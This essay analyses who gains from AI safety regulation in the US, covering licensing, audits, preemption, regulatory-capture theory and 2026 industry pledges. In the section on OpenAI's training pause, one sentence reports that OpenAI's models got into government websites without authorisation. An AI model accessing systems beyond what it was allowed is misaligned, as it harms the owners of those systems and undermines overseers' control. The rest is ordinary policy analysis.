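# Who gains from AI safety regulation, and how that shapes which rules are adopted

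## The proposed rules, the groups they affect and the meaning of regulatory capture

AI safety regulation covers laws, orders and proposals meant to reduce the chance of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead this group. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese firms including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models.

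Lawmakers have tended to define the harm narrowly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

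AI safety rules cost some people money and earn money for others, and both groups try to influence what lawmakers write. Observers disagree about who wins. Some think the rules end up protecting the leading companies from newcomers. Others think those companies gain most when they weaken or block rules. Still others think public pressure and broad coalitions are the deciding factor.

### The main kinds of rule

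Under **licensing**, a company needs official permission before it develops or releases a model. OpenAI openly advocated this in 2023, according to the think tank CSIS in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The American government has since disavowed mandatory licensing, then come close to imposing it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 included a clause saying that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. At the end of the month OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and delayed the general release until it received official approval in July. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, describes these steps together as a de facto licensing regime in *The Trump Administration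 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). However, the arrangement lacks the published criteria of an ordinary licence.

From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. This requirement resembles a licence but is closer to registration, because the statement identifies the company, its offices and, if it is privately held, its main owners.

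A **compute threshold** applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Illinois sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The European Union's AI Act sets it ten times lower, at 10^25, as MultiState notes in *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. American lawmakers usually add a financial test. In Illinois, the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, has a middle tier for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and a top tier where the corresponding figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A well-funded laboratory with modest revenue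 would avoid the heavier duties in Illinois but might well face them under the federal bill.

All three state laws require **published safety plans and incident reports**. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the Future of Privacy Forum, in *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, describes it as closely following California's model. A developer must publish and follow a plan for recognising dangerous capabilities, responding to them and protecting its model's parameters from theft. It must also report serious incidents to the state. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger, and California allows 15 days.

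Of the three, only Illinois requires **audits**, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version.

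The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers, requiring them to have an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests models or audits safety practices) monitor them continuously. Calling this licensing can be misleading, because the bill requires a licence for the evaluator but not for the model. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes a similar point about an earlier federal draft, which relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over release. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days by a final order, subject to court review.

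**Liability** rules settle who pays after harm has happened, and they can expand or limit developers' liability. A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would put a duty of care on AI firms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from the similarly named audit law, would limit liability. Under the text as introduced, a developer would owe nothing for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Lawyers call this kind of protection, given in return for meeting a stated standard, a safe harbour.

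Under **preemption**, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules on how people use AI.

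The effect of federal preemption on safety depends almost entirely on what replaces the state laws. A moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have displaced nearly all AI-specific state laws and "replaced them with essentially nothing", according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute also opposed the June draft, but wanted a similar bill with narrower preemption. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by accepting compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only if that standard requires audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

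### Who has a stake

The companies affected include frontier developers, large platform and cloud firms, which rent out computing power and sell other companies' models along with their own, and chip makers, whose sales rise with every larger training run. Open-weight developers release a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. They cannot recall a model or monitor how people use it, so a duty to report incidents or pay for them affects them differently than it does a company that runs its model on its own machines. Start-ups and their investors care about the cost of entering the market. Firms that deploy AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, mostly want reliable models and someone else to carry the legal risk. A single company can belong to several of these groups. Microsoft, for example, builds models, rents out computing power and puts AI into its own products.

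Evaluators would earn money from the rules by selling audits, lawyers by giving advice and handling lawsuits, and insurers by covering the claims. Safety groups want the rules on principle, unions want to protect their members' jobs and working conditions, and the general public wants, roughly, useful AI that does not hurt anyone. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries that a central AI regulator would become a chokepoint where licensed professions lobby for their own protection, for instance for a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with licensed work.

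The June 2026 draft drew objections from industry, civil society and labour groups, as the Washington Examiner described in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These groups therefore do not divide neatly into industry and everyone else.

### Concentrated and diffuse interests

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard explanation of why some of these groups participate heavily and others hardly at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit rule costs five developers $20 million a year each and is worth one dollar a year to each of 300 million people. The total benefit is three times the cost. But the developers' interest is concentrated, so each would rationally spend millions to block the rule. The public's interest is so diffuse that no citizen would give up an afternoon to support it, especially since citizens get the benefit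 whether or not they help.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses this reasoning to argue against new AI statutes. He expects the best-organised companies to bend any technology-specific rule in their favour, so he would rather leave AI to general law, such as the law of compensation for harm. But Olson's argument doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it indicates which groups will organise, not what they will lobby for. A company with $20 million at stake may find it cheaper to stop a rule than to reshape it into a barrier against rivals.

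The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that regulated industries always get the rules they want. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test that view, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on his 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*. The book sorts policies by whether their benefits and costs are each concentrated or spread out. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) describes the four resulting types, and each has a fair match among AI rules.

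Wilson used the term client politics for cases where a small group benefits and the costs are spread across many people. The Illinois liability shield fits, because a few developers would save a great deal and the cost would fall on future victims whom nobody can yet name. A requirement to publish safety plans does the opposite, since a handful of companies bear the cost and everybody shares the benefit. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because such a rule usually needs a politician or campaigner to organise people who would not organise themselves.

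Interest-group politics arises when costs and benefits are both concentrated. One example is a fight over where to set a compute threshold, since raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 relieves an identifiable set of firms and leaves their larger competitors with the duty. Majoritarian politics arises when costs and benefits are both diffuse. Few AI rules fit this category. The closest is a funding clause in the June draft, which would have given a federal agency $100 million a year to set standards and oversee audits. The money would have come from all taxpayers and benefited more or less all of them.

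The scheme has two weaknesses that matter a good deal for AI. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs or receive the benefits, which is normally the case with AI regulation. Nobody can predict who would die in a future catastrophe, or which companies will be above a given threshold in three years.

The other weakness is that the distribution of costs and benefits can change with the politics. Before an audit mandate passes, its gains are diffuse. Afterwards an auditing industry has revenue to defend, and entrepreneurial politics becomes interest-group politics. For this reason a Princeton teaching chapter, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, drops Wilson's distinction and looks at whether each side is organised. Its example of a group with no hope of organising is the future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who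 they are. The chapter adds that organised groups do not always win, because politicians may serve an unorganised public if they think it is likely to get angry and vote.

Combining the rules and the groups gives the expectations below. Each entry is a guess based on theory alone, and evidence could overturn it.

| Rule | Expected to gain | Expected to lose | Theory points both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
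| Licensing | Lawyers, evaluators | Start-ups and investors, open-weight developers, deployers who wait longer for models | Frontier developers, the public |
| Compute threshold (compared with the same duties for all) | Start-ups, open-weight developers below the line | Frontier developers; chip makers, if companies train smaller models to stay under the line | The public |
| Safety plans and incident reports | The public, safety groups, insurers who need the information | Developers with no such plans yet | Frontier developers that already publish them |
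| Mandatory audits | Evaluators, lawyers, safety groups | Developers only just large enough to qualify | The largest developers |
| Liability | Injured people, lawyers, insurers | Start-ups, open-weight developers, deployers | Large platform and cloud firms, which can pay and are therefore worth suing |
| Preemption | Frontier developers, platform and cloud firms, start-ups | Safety groups, unions, evaluators where state audits lapse | The public, depending on the federal rule that replaces the state ones |

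Most of the dispute is about the right-hand column. A licensing requirement delays a frontier developer's products and costs it money. It may also keep out competitors for whom the same procedure is a heavier burden. A company can benefit from a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Theory doesn't establish how large these effects are, so it can't settle whether the developer loses more from the delay than it gains from reduced competition.

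### When influence becomes capture

A company can gain from a rule even when nothing has gone wrong, so the table alone is not evidence of regulatory capture. The older and still most common sense of the term comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Commentators on AI usually use the term to mean that big companies want strict rules, such as licences, to keep small ones out.

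*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture more broadly. Capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and that outcome must result from industry's influence on policymakers. A rule that companies weakened or blocked can therefore be a case of capture, as can one they inflated. The bad outcome may lie in the policy's text, in weak or uneven enforcement, or in how the regulating institutions are set up. The FRONTIER Act guards against the last of these by requiring a yearly report to Congress on whether the evaluators are still independent of the AI industry.

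Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a rule that fails to serve the public. If companies successfully lobby for a rule that serves the public, that is not capture, and neither is a foolish rule that officials devised without industry help. Some industry involvement is even desirable, because companies know things about their systems that regulators need to learn. Lobbying totals, however large, cannot prove capture because they don't show whether the resulting rules serve the public.

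The first condition is hard to apply because somebody has to say what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts about this in 17 interviews and collected 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, innovation in three and competitiveness in two. The last two can conflict with harm prevention in a particular bill. Wei and colleagues leave open which outcomes count as capture of AI policy, and they warn against declaring a policy captured while it is still being debated. They also doubt the sincerity of some accusations, particularly from companies that stand to profit if the accusation is believed.

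California's two AI safety bills illustrate this problem. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Its successor, SB 53, requires no outside audits, allows 15 days for incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For someone who ranks harm prevention first, these weaker rules went against the public interest, so the first condition for capture is met. But someone who feared that SB 1047 would slow useful research would consider SB 53 the better law, and on that view there was no capture, however hard the companies lobbied.

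Even the first of these people would have to show that lobbying caused the change. The governor gave a different reason in his veto message, that the bill did not protect against risks from small developers. A sceptic may think this was a pretext, but would need evidence of his motive.

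## The view that safety rules protect the leading AI companies

Many critics think the leading AI companies want safety rules because the rules would hurt their competitors. OpenAI or Google could afford a licence or a yearly audit, but the expense might put a start-up out of business. Someone can believe that AI models are dangerous and still suspect that the companies warning about them hope to profit from the warnings.

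### The accusation

The best-known version of this view comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he borrowed "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for an alliance between people who want a rule on principle and those who want it for profit. Baptists supported Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, because they thought drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers got rich selling illegal liquor. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists are people who fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. He expects the bootleggers to win because sincere reformers give them cover.

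Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters presented it as the cure for banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. This is weak evidence because the banks might have grown just as fast without the law, and he offers no comparison.

Andreessen repeated the charge on a podcast a month later. He said big companies wanted a business that nobody could enter without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* that his firm would not say which companies he meant. Andreessen has a stake in the question, since his firm backs start-ups and he sat on the board of Meta, which then favoured open models. He does add in his essay that attacking people's motives doesn't answer their arguments.

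In a post on X in October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry, and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Vice President JD Vance made the point more mildly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials ought to ask whom it would benefit. Harrison (2025) quotes Vance in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* and argues that each large company's stance follows from how it makes money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested in closed models and sold the computing power to run them, while Meta mainly wanted better models for its own products. If that is right, it explains both Meta's complaints about its rivals and their enthusiasm for rules.

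The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They first argued that malicious developers would ignore a licence requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, which keep getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, cost less than $1 million to train. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

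Under licensing, only a handful of companies could build the best models. Thousands of apps running on one model would share its security flaws, and a job applicant might face the same rejection from every employer that used the same hiring tool. Licensed companies would also find it easier to dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

Two complaints about licensing, that it protects the incumbents and that anyone can train a model cheaply and evade it, can both be true only if the rule deters some developers and not others. For example, a start-up with investors and an office would obey it, and a criminal group wouldn't. That is plausible for cheap models but much less so for the most expensive ones, whose developers are few and easy to find. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a licence for only the largest models is "perhaps" more feasible, though they think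 enforcing it would still take extraordinary government powers.

### What an industry wants from the state

George Stigler's article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) underlies all these arguments. Stigler started from the state's power to coerce. A government can collect taxes and tell firms what to do without their consent, which no private company can lawfully do. An industry that gets hold of this power can use it to get a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product (or promote goods that people buy along with it), or have the state fix prices.

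Control of entry is the most valuable of these, because it lets existing firms keep what they gain from the others. Without it, subsidies and fixed high prices attract new firms, which share the gains until little is left for the old ones. Stigler's example was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

In return, the industry must give politicians the votes and money they need. It supplies campaign contributions, campaign workers and the votes of people whose living depends on it, and it must make up for the votes that the policy loses. The policy usually loses few votes because, as Olson argued, the losers rarely organise.

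In AI, a licensing requirement would control who can enter the market. A ban on open-weight models would restrict a substitute for closed models, since a company that can run a free model has less reason to pay for a closed one.

Stigler's most quoted line, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", usually appears without the sentence before it, which allows that an industry may seek regulation or have it "thrust upon it" (Marginal Revolution, *Quote of the Day*, 2018). The dispute is over how often each happens. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment of Stigler's article in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, found too many cases of industries fighting new regulation for his theory to explain how rules begin. It found the theory more insightful about what happens to rules afterwards. The theory is therefore weakest for new rules, and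 lawmakers wrote nearly all the AI rules in question after 2022.

Stigler also thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, because politicians care about votes as well as market share. The biggest firms therefore don't get everything they want. Under the American oil import quotas of his day, small refiners got larger quotas relative to their size than big refiners did. Exemptions for small AI developers are roughly what he would have expected.

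### When a costly rule pays

Safety rules cost the leading companies money, so the critics need to explain how those companies could still profit from them. Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed how in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, using a model of one dominant firm surrounded by small firms that take the market price as given. If a rule raises everyone's production costs, the small firms cut back, the price rises, and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. It gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does.

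The Pennington litigation, a coal case, shows how safety rules might protect the leading AI companies. Large mining companies allegedly welcomed an industry-wide wage agreement that raised their own wage bill. The agreement raised smaller mines' costs more, because those mines used more labour and fewer machines.

The size of the price rise depends on three quantities: the dominant firm's market share (s), the sensitivity of buyers to price (e) and the sensitivity of the small firms' output to price (f). The last two are elasticities, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in price. With the dominant firm's output held fixed, Salop and Scheffman's condition works out as:

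price rise ÷ rise in rivals' marginal cost = 1 ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

In an invented example, the leader has half the market, e is 1 and f is 2. The ratio is one half, so a rule that adds $1.00 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by 50 cents. If the rule adds 30 cents to the leader's cost per unit, the leader gains 20 cents on each unit. If buyers are more sensitive to price, with e at 4, the price rises by only 20 cents under the same rule, and the leader loses 10 cents on each unit.

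For AI, the formula implies that a safety rule benefits the leading companies only under demanding conditions. Buyers must have no alternative. If a bank can switch to a Chinese open-weight model that the rule doesn't reach, e is high and the leading companies mostly just bear the cost of complying. The leader's own costs must also rise very little. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may cost a dominant firm almost nothing while it shuts rivals out, and this is most likely when the standard describes what the firm already does. For example, a duty to publish a safety plan adds little cost for a developer that already publishes one. Dickinson thinks large technology companies seek such standards by presenting their internal procedures to lawmakers as "best practices".

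The formula concerns marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, but audits, safety plans and licence applications are mostly fixed costs, which stay the same whether a company answers a thousand queries or a billion. A fixed cost doesn't make rivals raise their prices in the short run, so it helps the leader only if it drives rivals out or stops new ones from starting. The critics therefore need to show that particular firms would have competed without the rule. A later section covers what compliance has cost small developers.

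Exempting small developers can turn a rule that would have helped the leading companies into one that hurts them. The heavier duties in Illinois and in the federal FRONTIER Act fall only on large developers. If small rivals face no new cost, they don't cut back, the price doesn't rise, and the large companies bear the expense alone. Critics can answer that such exemptions cover only firms too small to threaten the leaders, and that a start-up loses its exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor. This is a reasonable worry about a low threshold, but a company earning the $500 million a year that triggers the Illinois duties can afford an auditor. The objection is stronger against a compute threshold that lawmakers never update, because falling compute prices bring more firms over it each year.

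A safety rule may be worth having even if the leading companies gain from it. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) adds up the gains and losses of buyers and sellers and finds that the total can be positive or negative, even when the dominant firm profits. The paper leaves out effects outside the market, which it treats as probably small. But preventing harm outside the market is the purpose of AI safety rules, since the victims of an AI-assisted pathogen need not be customers of any AI company.

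Companies can also gain from a rule because it makes everyone's product safer. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a general-purpose developer whose system a specialist firm adapts for a particular use. Well-chosen requirements on both firms can leave both better off. Weak requirements that fall mainly on the specialist can lead to less spending on safety than having no rule. A developer's support for a rule is therefore more suspicious when the duties fall on its customers.

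### Why AI might be especially open to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf makes the academic argument in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025). He doesn't oppose safety rules, which researchers and most of the public support, but he advises care in how governments make them. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. This is narrower than the definition used so far, because a company that merely blocked a good rule would not obviously count.

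Dickinson picks out three of his reasons for thinking AI especially vulnerable: the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These could combine when an agency has to write a testing standard for systems it has never trained or run, and so asks the companies that have. The companies might describe their own tests, in good faith or otherwise, and the standard would end up fitting those tests. A developer with a different design or less money would then have to rebuild its process to match.

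According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf thinks captured rules could entrench incumbents, stifle competition and put up unjust barriers that hurt smaller developers and the public. He also reviews proposals for preventing capture and finds them inadequate. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) shares the concern about entrenchment. It adds that a regulator strong enough to control the leading laboratories could also punish those that fall out of political favour, a danger that talk of capture tends to hide.

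Metcalf's three reasons support the conclusion that AI companies can influence rules but, like Olson's argument, they don't show in which direction. Finding that out requires looking at what companies have asked for.

### OpenAI's proposal for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that Congress should create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said much the same soon afterwards. Critics have cited Altman's testimony ever since. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and was widely thought to be ahead, so a licensing requirement could have helped protect its lead.

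However, the proposal covered only the most powerful models. That same month, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that companies and open-source projects below a high threshold should not need licences or audits. In 2023, the developers near that threshold were firms like Google, which could afford a licence fee. Any barrier the proposal created would therefore have been against challengers that did not yet exist.

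OpenAI has since stopped asking for licences, which fits the accusation badly. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company that expected licensing to protect its lead would presumably have kept asking for it, unless it had decided that Congress would never agree. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits the accusation well. According to the forum post *Reverse regulatory capture*, the company had lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the EU's strictly regulated "high risk" category.

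But Dickinson notes that in March 2025 OpenAI also wrote to the White House recommending that the government ban models from DeepSeek, which it called "state-controlled". Weeks earlier, news of DeepSeek's cheap open-weight model had wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of companies such as Nvidia. This is closer to Stigler's idea than the licence was, because OpenAI was asking the state to remove a named competitor. Its security concerns about a Chinese laboratory may well have been sincere, and they would also have justified the ban if OpenAI had no product to sell. OpenAI's interest therefore can't settle whether the ban was a good idea.

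By September 2026, Altman was welcoming a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" in response to a proposal that the leading companies restrain themselves.

### The slowdown pledges and the antitrust suit

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its systems from inside the company. Altman agreed the same day and promised to do the same. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar pledges, according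 to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would make a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The evidence the article describes is mostly public: an essay and some approving replies. A court would have to decide whether the companies made an agreement or their executives only held the same opinion.

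The economic worry behind the suit is sound. Each leading company spends heavily on training because the others do. If they all eased off together, each would save money, and customers would keep paying for products that improved more slowly. The slowdown would be profitable even if every executive cared only about safety.

The September arrangement was poorly designed to work as a cartel, though. Only two of the four companies made commitments, so the other two were free to carry on and take customers from them. Meta and the Chinese developers had not pledged anything. Most importantly, a voluntary slowdown places no burden on companies outside it and gives those that are behind time to catch up, whereas controlling entry would hold them back.

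OpenAI then went further than its pledge. On 25 September it paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. A cartel member does not profit by withholding a finished model while competitors keep selling theirs. Self-interest might still explain OpenAI's decisions, because it had just disclosed that its models had got into government websites without authorisation, and another incident could have harmed it more than a delay.

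The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American antitrust law similarly allows competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. So the four companies risk a lawsuit if they agree among themselves to slow down, but they may lawfully ask Congress to slow everybody down. Asking Congress poses the greater risk of entrenchment, because a law would also bind firms that could not survive the slowdown.

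Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and suggested that the government mediate the talks between companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. A waiver that let companies compare test results would threaten competition much less than one that let them agree on release dates.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to Lau and colleagues, it commits their companies to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. More companies joined than had made pledges, but none of these measures limits the speed of AI development. The accord also doesn't bind start-ups, so for now it can't raise rivals' costs. It could do so if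 Congress or a state wrote it into law for every company, and the signatories would already be in compliance.

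## The view that companies gain most by weakening or blocking rules

A voluntary accord like the one of September 2026 places little burden on its signatories and may lead Congress to delay a law. People who fear too little regulation think companies usually use their influence to seek this outcome. They expect companies to make voluntary promises readily but resist legal duties.

Blocking a rule saves money for frontier developers, start-ups and their investors alike, so companies that would disagree over licences can unite against having any. By contrast, rules that keep rivals out are profitable only under the demanding conditions of Salop and Scheffman's model, and only for firms already in the market. Opposing a bill is also easier than shaping one. An American bill has to get through committees, two chambers (in Congress and nearly every state) and a governor or president, and its opponents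 can stop it at any of these stages.

### A politician who trades profit against votes

The economist Sam Peltzman recalled that for about a decade the main theory of regulation held that compact interest groups, usually producers, dominated regulators' decisions. His 1976 article asked what the regulator gains from this.

In Peltzman's model, the regulator sets a price to win political support. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers vote, and rises with the industry's profit, because firms back politicians who help them. The regulator raises the price until another small increase would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from the industry. The resulting price is always lower than the monopoly price, which the industry would choose for itself. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a small cut from it costs firms almost nothing and still pleases consumers.

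The same reasoning works for a safety rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule has a strictness s from 0 to 10, and that one more step of strictness prevents harm worth 10 − s and costs the industry s. The best rule for society has a strictness of 5, where the two are equal. If the politician counts a dollar of industry cost three times as heavily as a dollar of public harm, because the firms notice their costs and most voters don't notice the harm, the balance becomes 10 − s = 3s. This gives a strictness of 2.5, half the best level for society. If an accident then makes voters care twice as much about the harm, the balance becomes 2 × (10 − s) = 3s and the strictness rises to 4.

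On this reasoning, dilution should be much more common than outright defeat. Peltzman's theory gives less support to the expectation that AI companies will keep winning, though. He thought regulators would favour producers in slumps and consumers in booms, when firms can more easily give up some profit. He was writing about prices, but if the same holds for safety, AI companies should find it harder to get weak rules while their sales are growing fast.

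### How firms wear a rule down

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) is a collection of studies of how special interests influence regulators. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where organised firms make a regulation less robust than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They may do this while officials are drafting, applying or enforcing the rule. These firms want fewer duties and needn't mind if competitors benefit too, whereas firms in Stigler's kind of capture want duties that their competitors can't meet.

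Much of this weakening can happen after a law has passed. Illinois, for example, lets a developer restrict what its auditor may copy or note down. An agency could interpret this clause in developers' favor, perhaps because it had few staff and relied on developers for technical help. That could leave auditors with little to work from, without a vote in the legislature. *Reverse regulatory capture* adds that broad standards are more exposed to this than specific rules, because they give officials more discretion and companies more room to persuade them informally. Current AI laws rely heavily on broad standards, such as a duty to have a plan for dangerous capabilities.

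In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea". Carpenter tries to make it more rigorous by requiring anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that firms acted deliberately and strongly enough to cause the move.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. Someone who preferred California's SB 1047 might call the milder SB 53 weakly captured, but that wouldn't mean California should have passed nothing.

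Companies sometimes benefit from lax regulation without capturing regulators or lobbying for it. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed the racially targeted housing adverts that Facebook's platform made possible. The expert thought technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and lacked the means to apply the rules online.

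### The Wei interviews

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when no American, British or EU authority was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The study is now mainly a record of early industry influence on AI rules.

The team found its experts through their jobs in government or civil society, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and personal referrals, and deliberately invited people with different politics and backgrounds. Two were current or former congressional staffers, five came from universities or research organisations, and six came from American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations. Three worked in EU civil society and one at a British think tank. One interview was with a group, so the number of people was slightly higher than these counts. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops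 general-purpose models.

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were involved and what they wanted. He then showed the expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most at that time, whether any were missing and what examples the expert could give. Two of the researchers drew up categories for the answers, the other two sorted the transcripts independently, and the first pair settled the disagreements, which were few. The numbers of interviews that treated a channel as important include these:

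| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meeting officials in private, at briefings and at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Steering research through grants, computing power and joint projects |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and publicising favourable examples |
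| Status | 7 | Using the prestige of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting press events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money to campaigns, or favours such as speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

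Companies often set the agenda by warning that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China. A former congressional staffer said companies also like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A think tank expert thought the companies' voluntary safety plans also set the agenda, because lawmakers would use them as a starting point.

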